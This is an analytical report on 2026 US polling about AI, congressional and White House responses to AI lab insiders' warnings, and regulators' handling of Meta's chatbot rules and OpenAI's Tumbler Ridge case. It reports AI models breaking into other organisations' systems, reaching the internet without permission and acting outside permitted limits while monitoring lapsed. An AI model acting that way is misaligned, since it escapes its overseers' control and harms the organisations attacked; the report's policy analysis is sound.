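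| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | 64% | 76% | 54% | Counted with the party they lean towards |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and offered almost the same four choices, yet their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error would explain only about four of those points. Most of the rest probably comes from Quinnipiac's condition about safety, which gave people a reason to slow down and a point at which development could resume. Someone who wants AI companies to keep going might still accept a pause for testing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop altogether. In CBS's poll, 12% did, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)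 accordingly reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

None of the five questions mentioned China, whose progress is President Trump's main argument against slowing down. In response to a different question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

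Results on regulation are just as lopsided. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans, 56% among independents and 57% among people who said they loved the technology. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on 2 October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, based on a poll by two Harris companies for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies.

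However, the word "bipartisan" appeals to people, and support for an agency looks weaker when they can choose among several regulators. Navigator asked people to name the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. A third picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts from outside both government and the industry. AI companies got 21%, which may seem high given that 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

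### Whether opinion changed after September

Navigator's 66% was six points higher than its December 2025 figure. Its surveys usually have about 1,000 respondents. With two samples of that size, the 95% margin of error for the change is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34/1,000), or about 4.2 percentage points, so the increase looks real.

But polls are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population. AP-NORC's published margin is about 1.37 times what the formula gives for its 2,140 respondents. The same adjustment would raise Navigator's margin to 5.8 points. The six-point increase would then be only just outside sampling error, and the true increase could be anything from almost zero to about 12 points. Support for regulation probably grew, but the exact figure is too imprecise to rely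 on.

Even a precise figure could not be credited to one disclosure, because the two surveys were ten months apart. In that time OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, Trump rejected the idea, and the midterm campaign began. Opinion had also started to turn earlier. A survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, published before Coxon resigned, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share had been 40% in 2023, so part of the apparent shift was a return to an earlier level.

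Navigator found a much clearer change in attention. It asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in early October. For samples of 1,000, the adjusted margin of error on the change since August is a little over four points, so the ten-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

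This timing is consistent with September's warnings having made people think more about AI, but it doesn't show which warning had the effect. To isolate Coxon's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question a few days before 8 September and again a few days after. Even then, OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough, announced the same day, could also have changed the answers. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare and that most surveys are run only once. Two of the few exceptions are YouGov series on automation and machine intelligence, which have new readings only twice a year.

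The Economist and YouGov asked about the pace of AI both before and after the summer. In May, 71% of respondents thought it was too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say AI development moving too fast* (2026), and the October figure was also 71%. The two results are not quite comparable, because October's sample was registered voters, 7% of whom said they didn't know, whereas May's answers add up to 100% without don't-knows. Excluding the don't-knows raises October's figure to 76%. Concern either stayed level or rose by about five points, which is not much more than sampling error.

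Quinnipiac also found little change. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in its March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) did find a rise in concern. YouGov conducted that survey from 18 to 21 September, soon after the warnings. But Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a person could easily become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing what they expect from AI at work or at school.

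The bigger change may be in the gap between the parties. From May to October, the share of Democrats who told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast rose from 77% to 82%, while the share of Republicans fell from 68% to 59%. These shifts are less certain than the totals because each party's results come from a few hundred people, and they also depend on how many people answered "don't know". Liberals and conservatives have diverged in a similar way over a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

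Trump's public opposition to a slowdown may have influenced Republicans that autumn. It can't explain the whole gap, because liberals and conservatives had three years to diverge. Both sides probably hear the warnings, since coverage prompted about as much discussion among Republicans as among Democrats in the 2017 experiment, but they seem to draw different conclusions.

### Jobs, electricity bills and insiders' warnings

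One sceptical view is that people worry about AI because of things that affect them directly, such as their jobs, their electricity bills or a nearby data centre, and that resignations from AI labs in San Francisco have little to do with it. Plenty of evidence supports this. In February, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses.

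People can worry about AI taking jobs without hearing from a whistleblower. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) points out that this worry had also appeared throughout earlier research, including among teenagers. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten people in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, while only 6% expected an increase. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers now fear technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

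By the autumn, however, safety worries were at least as common as economic ones. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose the economy, and 35% chose effects on society, such as fake content. The safety option covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as a threat to humanity, so it could include people worried only about phone fraud. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported that goal, and that protecting workers rated about as highly.

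Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Coxon, Hubinger and the Axios sources were mostly warning about the second danger, which was the greater worry for a large minority of adults.

The sceptics therefore seem right that much of the concern started with job losses and electricity bills, but by September these no longer accounted for all of it. The same person can also have both kinds of worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator* (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The film came out in 1984, so at least some of the public's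 fear of rogue machines is older than the AI labs.

### Protests and votes

Action is the hardest of the three to find. Protesters demonstrated outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, the day the Times published its article about the ignored emails. The caption of the Associated Press photograph that Hendrix reproduces doesn't give a crowd size. A photograph that Fortune published on 8 October shows people with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, and its caption calls them "a small group". Neither picture is evidence of a mass movement. The conference, rather than that day's disclosure, seems to have drawn the San Francisco protesters, since people normally plan protests around events they know about in advance.

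A politician deciding whether to act on AI will care more about votes. Where AI ranks among voters' concerns depends heavily on how many issues a pollster lets people choose. In Navigator's poll, where people could pick five, 21% chose AI, which put it level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). In a poll of 1,502 registered voters that September, AI came last of 13 issues, even though half of the respondents thought it was moving too fast. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that this poll was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. That makes the result more believable, because his organisation would have preferred AI to rank higher.

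Fear of extinction makes surprisingly little difference to these priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In total, 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but 25% of all voters believed this and still left AI out of their top two issues. So only roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 6% of voters in general. Either most people who expected extinction did not mean their answer very seriously, or they saw no point in voting on something they thought politicians couldn't prevent.

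That survey came before the summer's break-ins. By October AI had clearly risen up the list, but it had not reached the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' concerns in the week before the election. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue had just reached a new high.

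Data centres were more clearly an election issue. The Associated Press reported that they had become prominent in major races, and a candidate can promise to block one in a particular town. Control of a frontier model is harder to campaign on. Bores, who was closely identified with AI regulation, lost his race for Congress in New York, but the industry's opposition makes it hard to tell what voters there thought of the issue.

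Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, while 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Hendrix notes a Washington Post report that Democrats were using Trump's resistance to regulation against him in the midterms. Because 86% of adults favoured independent safety standards, a member of Congress would take little risk with voters by supporting them. But most voters would also be unlikely to punish a member who did nothing, which gives party leaders, donors and the companies more influence over the decision.

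## How the US Congress responds

Several members of Congress commented on Jacob Coxon's posts within a day. Members can comment quickly and without permission, but almost everything else Congress can do about an AI company depends on the majority party's leaders and committee chairs. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2026.

### From a statement to a floor vote

A member who wants to act on a disclosure has seven main tools. The table lists them roughly from least to most effort.

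| Tool | Who has to agree | What it can make a lab do |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The member | Nothing |
| Oversight letter | The member and any co-signers | Nothing, though a refusal to answer may look bad |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | Nothing, if the lab declines the invitation |
| Subpoena | The chair or a majority of the committee, depending on its rules | Testify or hand over documents, or risk prosecution for contempt |
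| Bill | The sponsor | Nothing until it becomes law |
| Markup | The chair, to schedule it, and a majority, to approve the bill | Nothing yet |
| Floor vote | Party leaders, to schedule it, then a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate | Obey the law, once both chambers have passed the same text and the president has signed it |

Any member can introduce a bill alone, but this step is far down the table because the sponsor then needs a committee chair to schedule a markup and party leaders to find time on the floor. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so even a bill that every Republican supported needed seven more votes to reach 60.

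The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass it on the spot, and it passes unless a colleague objects. Asking and objecting both take almost no effort, and objections stopped two AI safety bills in the autumn of 2026.

The response to OpenAI's insiders in 2024 shows that members of Congress act less often when the action demands more of them. OpenAI received at least three letters from members that summer. Senator Schatz and his colleagues wrote after employees warned that the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, Whistleblower Network News reported. Senator Grassley's letter cited the insiders' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in its footnotes, along with the Washington Post article about it. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative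 Lori Trahan asked how the company treated whistleblowers, so that they could judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary".

There is little doubt about what prompted these letters, because the members named the disclosures they were responding to. Congress used hearings and bills, which take more work than letters, less often. Saunders testified at a Senate hearing that September, and eight months later Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which then stalled in committee.

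### Three weeks in September 2026

The bill with the best prospects that autumn predated Coxon's resignation. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, had moved a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress. Aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on that one (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working with Thune and Klobuchar. He had cancelled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

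On 10 September, about a day and a half after Coxon's posts, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the law should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns on 9 September, so the disagreement was already public when the first article appeared. Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to any action that year.

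Other members tried to use the moment to advance their own bills. By 15 September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger, as quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The passages Solender quotes concern the summer's break-ins, which the companies had announced themselves, and do not mention any resignations. He still credits the insiders' warnings with reviving several older proposals. Both explanations could be right, since a senator with an existing bill could have cited the break-ins as evidence while counting on the resignations to get the letter noticed.

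Some of the activity he lists took very little effort. Two House members announced an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, whose aims include a federal framework. A caucus is only a group of members with a shared interest, and it cannot hold a markup or issue a subpoena. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, to be created only if his party won the House.

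House Speaker Mike Johnson had by then made clear that the House would not act before its six-week recess, which would last until after the election on 3 November. At a press conference on 15 September he said the industry's fears of extinction were overstated. In the Senate, the Republican whip, John Barrasso, told Roll Call that he saw no solution close to a vote. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon's posts.

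John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wanted to require an emergency off switch for AI systems, controlled by the companies rather than the government. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him calling a broader AI bill "impossible" before the election, and probably in the weeks after it too. He planned to ask for unanimous consent to pass the requirement on 16 September. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

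On 29 September, 19 days after the report of momentum, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, and that he was "frustrated by that." That same day, the New York Times published its article about the ignored emails, and Trump and AI executives signed the White House accord. The talks had already stalled, so neither event can explain the standstill, but the accord gave reluctant Republicans another reason to wait.

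Cruz also blocked the Democrats' AI Safety Board bill. Its sponsor, Mark Warner of Virginia, promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 1 October 2026). The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, subjects that had little or no organised opposition.

#### The bill that was not finished

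Some news coverage described the Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz bill as if it already existed. On 12 September, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) called Cruz a co-sponsor of legislation with Thune and Klobuchar, and credited Coxon's posts with persuading all three to support it.

Both claims are wrong. The three senators were negotiating a bill, and a senator can co-sponsor a bill only after somebody has introduced it. Stan wrote on 14 September that nobody had published a text, and Roll Call found the same a day later. At the end of the month, Everett and Gold were still unsure whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. Coxon did not bring the three together either. Thune and Klobuchar had worked on the subject in the previous Congress, and Cruz had scheduled and cancelled his markup before Coxon resigned. At most,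 the posts may have sped up talks already under way.

The same article states that Congress had ignored every earlier insider. The letters and hearing of 2024 contradict that, although they led to no AI safety law.

### What the main bills would do

| Proposal | Main provisions | Date or stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, House) | Large developers publish safety frameworks, covering whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk; state laws on AI development give way for three years | Draft in June 2026, introduced on 23 July |
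| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz talks | A duty to design against catastrophic risks; a federal power to block the release of unsafe models; state AI laws give way | No published text |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department runs a programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Lieu and Moran bill (House) | Powerful models must have an off switch; the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Already in circulation before September 2026 |
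| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Companies must have an off switch, which they control | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |

Most of these ideas are older than the September disclosures. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced that bill two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, but the sponsors had already developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, the broad draft they released in June. That draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's interest goes back at least to her 2024 letter with Warren, so OpenAI's whistleblowers may have had some influence on her bill two years later.

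The duty of care in the Senate talks would require a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, rather than follow a list of rules. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask a company for proof that it had taken those steps. If the government judged a model unsafe and blocked its release, the company could go to federal court. Stan notes that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

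Of these proposals, the duty of care comes closest to addressing what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack. A power to block releases would not have stopped the research prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it. An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI took twelve days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its own models. If the commerce secretary had asked OpenAI that spring to prove that it was testing its models with reasonable care, the two employees' emails about poor monitoring would have been strong evidence that it was not, provided they reached the government. But OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to emphasise other documents. Even a well-designed duty of care would therefore work much better alongside protection for employees who report to the department.

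### What divides the supporters

#### Binding standards or industry rules

Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He still wanted AI companies to write their own rules first, as in a "Manhattan Project", with consequences for any firm that broke them. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Cantwell wanted strong federal standards from the start and objected to letting the industry do as it liked.

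Tillis's approach has the advantage that the companies understand their models better than Congress does. Its weakness is that a company competing with its rivals will probably draft a rule it can already meet.

#### Who runs the tests

Stan considers model testing the main dispute in the Senate talks. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, and Cantwell called for independent testing. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman had come to Washington in June to ask Congress to fund testing instead of requiring government approval for each model. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to handle testing. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to handle it "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than the national security agencies.

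Trahan's point matters for disclosures because a tester that published its results could settle claims like those of the Axios sources without anyone having to leak. Testers in a classified programme might learn just as much, but the public would still depend on insiders for the results.

#### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have overridden only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, so states could still have regulated how people use them, according to Roll Call. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that federal rules would take over their role.

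The White House had already made the constitutional and strategic case in a March 2026 framework, which described AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. The framework would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. The argument is strongest for the largest models. A lab trains a model once and then offers it in every state, so the strictest state's rules can end up governing the whole country.

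Cantwell objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The override also made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it. LawAI wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

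Some Republicans and Democrats had already worked together against standalone preemption. The News International reports that Cruz's earlier campaign to stop states from regulating AI lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. Most senators evidently wanted something in exchange for overriding state law, most obviously a serious federal safety standard. The two questions are therefore now in the same bill, and a dispute over either can defeat both.

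If a federal law replaced SB 53 without an equally enforceable requirement that labs follow their published safety frameworks, lab employees in California would lose one of their most practical grounds for making a protected whistleblower report.

### The opponents' reasons

Johnson's main concern was China. He said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, without the government telling them to. "But we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he said, because America would lose its edge. The strongest version of this argument is about safety as well as power. A rule that binds only American labs would not slow foreign ones, so if advanced AI is dangerous no matter who builds it, the country would give up its lead and still face the same danger.

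But none of the bills in the table imposes a moratorium. Publishing a safety framework would not make a lab lose its lead, and neither would most tests it could run while preparing a launch. Johnson's argument is stronger against a power to block releases, and strongest against the pause proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts part of Johnson's argument. Newsweek reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that he would support a verifiable pause only if it were global and included China, which he thinks unlikely. He would rather slow China through export controls on chips and better security at the labs, so that democracies could regulate AI strongly without falling behind.

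Other opponents doubted the danger itself. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Johnson thought the warnings were overstated. Their doubts were not unreasonable given what insiders had made public by mid-September, since Coxon had offered no test results or documents. But Johnson could have sought better evidence. On 10 August, Casar and 18 colleagues had asked him to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). They also wanted to hear from independent experts, who could have included sceptics.

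A third group trusted the government's existing powers. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote. Hawley agreed that the administration was already doing some informal testing, which he welcomed, but he wanted a law to ensure it continued. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that export controls already limit the industry and that future restraints might draw on product liability law. But liability and criminal law mostly apply after somebody has been harmed, so they give officials little to act on when an employee reports a danger that has not yet caused harm and breaks no rule.

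Barrasso's more ordinary reason was that the Senate had other priorities and few working days left. That was probably enough for many of his colleagues, since most voters were far less concerned about AI than about inflation.

### Greg Casar's letters to OpenAI

While the bills stalled, House Democrats kept writing letters. On 10 August, Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, first wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, in a letter on which The Next Web counted 29 signatures. The members were responding to OpenAI's own announcement rather than to a whistleblower, and they wrote to Anthropic the same day.

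OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its published reports and the two outside reviews. Two days later, Casar (2026) replied that this was insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, and he did not accept a few days of supervised access for investigators chosen by the company as a substitute. He also noted that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the alert of 19 July, and that testing had continued each time.

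His letter lists nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered. Among them were:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests;
- whether monitoring systems had been off during earlier tests, as some reports claimed;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place beforehand;
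- what had happened to the passwords and data that the models took.

Casar complained that Anthropic had also not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar gave both companies until 15 September to reply properly, but the deadline had no legal force.

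Casar wrote again on 29 October, after the Times had reported the two employees' warnings and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Twenty House Democrats signed the new letter, which gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. Constantin reports that the members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anybody else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

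They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. According to the letter, the pause covered training, testing and the models' use of tools.

Members complained that OpenAI's August reply had left out the employees' warnings. Casar's list from 2 September gives the company some support, because none of its nine items covers whether staff had raised concerns beforehand. OpenAI could therefore say that it had not withheld an answer to a direct question, although the warnings were plainly relevant to Casar's questions about monitoring. Casar could hardly have asked about emails he did not know existed. Members of Congress without a subpoena can often get only the information they know to request, and insiders can tell them what to request.

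The October letter had nine fewer signatures than the August one, but it came during a House recess, in the last week of an election campaign. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean that members care less about whistleblowers than about break-ins.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December, three weeks after the deadline, though it may have answered the members privately. It had already said that it dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, a point the letter acknowledges. The researchers say they shared no confidential information outside the company. Only a committee or a court could compel both sides to produce their records.

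### After the election

On 24 November, Axios reported that insiders at AI companies doubted their companies' newest models could ever be safe to release. Four senators had responded by the next day. Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that the "people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm", and wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies at once. Schatz attacked colleagues who proposed waiting until the following year, calling the delay "absolutely indefensible". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Congress had to act. Mills reports that Sanders demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

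The story clearly prompted these statements, which followed it within a day, and Kelly referred to its sources. But a statement was also the easiest response for the senators to make. The four also disagreed about the remedy. Kelly's examiners could work at a lab that continued to train new models, whereas Sanders wanted the training to stop. None of the four was a Republican, although Republicans would control the Senate for another five weeks.

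Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup during the lame-duck session, but there was no sign of one by early December. Newsweek found that bills on subjects ranging from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. Kennedy had predicted in September that a broad bill would be impossible in those weeks, and that looked accurate so far. Whistleblower protection could still pass in the annual defence bill if Grassley and Coons could keep their amendment in it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

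Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will take over the committees. Some members want new bodies to deal with AI. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The law that created it required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed, so its members did not have to rely on letters or leaks. Because the AI labs are private companies rather than a government agency like the commission, Congress would need to impose a similar duty on them for Slotkin's committee to learn as much.

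George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the off-switch bill. The caucus will have no formal powers, but it could bring Democrats some Republican votes if they control the House. Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI, though a senator's declaration has no legal effect.

Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that Congress will act against the AI industry. He argues that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and pay for the campaigns of the politicians who pass them. Replying to a post in which Amodei promised to argue for strong guardrails, he wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." Unlike Johnson, Massie does not deny that AI needs controlling, but he thinks a president and cabinet would have to do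 it.

The change of majority will matter most for hearings and subpoenas, the tools in the middle of the table, because they don't need Trump's signature or, in most committees, any Republican support. From January, a Democratic chair could make OpenAI hand over the two employees' emails and all of its executives' replies. To pass a law, Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto if Trump issues one.

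## How the White House, regulators and other governments respond

On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz and Klobuchar said their Senate talks had stalled, President Trump signed a safety agreement with six AI companies. He could do this without legislation. Presidents, ministers and regulators can often respond to a disclosure within days because they already have the legal powers they need or choose a response that requires none.

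A minister can ask a company's executives to explain themselves, and most will, since they may soon want something from the same government. Regulators can demand information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, for example, can order a company to answer detailed questions and go to court if it refuses. Attorneys general can investigate under existing laws, such as those against misleading consumers. A government can also make a voluntary deal, which requires only the companies' consent.

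The fastest of these responses are not binding. A company can leave a meeting without promising anything, and a president can drop a deal as quickly as he made it. Companies must comply with information orders and investigations, but officials can use these only where an older law covers the problem. Older laws cover child safety much better than the control of frontier models.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

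On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its 200-odd pages set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, to give false information as long as they labelled it false, and to write arguments that demeaned people because of their race. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

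Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had deleted the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them mistakes that contradicted the company's policies. Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had questioned. The most important change therefore came before publication and before any official had commented.

Senator Hawley opened an inquiry the next day through the subcommittee he chairs. He asked Meta for every draft of the rules and the names of the people responsible, and gave it until 19 September. In October he and Senator Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban minors' access to AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance.

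On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, citing the leaked rules and warning that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. The letter imposed no duties, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection law, so companies had more reason to fear it than most letters from members of Congress. A week earlier, Texas's attorney general had opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had misled people by presenting their products as mental health support.

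On 11 September, four weeks after the article, the FTC sent compulsory orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they tested and monitored the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The leak was probably not the only reason for the orders. Most of the recipients had nothing to do with Meta's rules, and in late August a California couple had sued OpenAI over their teenage son's death.

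The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, without accusing any company of breaking the law. The answers can lead to enforcement later, but such studies are slow. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

Meta made further changes long before then. At the end of August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls.

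The leaked rules showed what Meta had allowed its chatbots to do, but not how often they had done it. Hawley and the attorneys general could object to the written permission without knowing this or understanding how a language model works, and Meta could not argue that they had misunderstood the technology.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 20 February The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to tell the police about the attacker's ChatGPT account. The company's monitoring had flagged the account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it and the company banned the account.

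OpenAI said it referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that test. It contacted the Canadian police after the attack. The Journal's sources had disclosed how the company handled a dangerous user, which is a matter of safety practice even though they had not disclosed a dangerous model.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned senior OpenAI staff to Ottawa, where they met him and several other ministers on 24 February. He said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later, OpenAI wrote to him describing changes to its safety procedures. It had made its test for referring users to police more flexible, so that a user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better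 detection of banned users who return. OpenAI disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, and said it would have reported the first one under the new rules.

OpenAI changed its policy six days after the article, although Canada had no AI law for ministers to enforce. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Solomon said every option was open, but he had little leverage beyond public anger and the threat of new legislation. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter.

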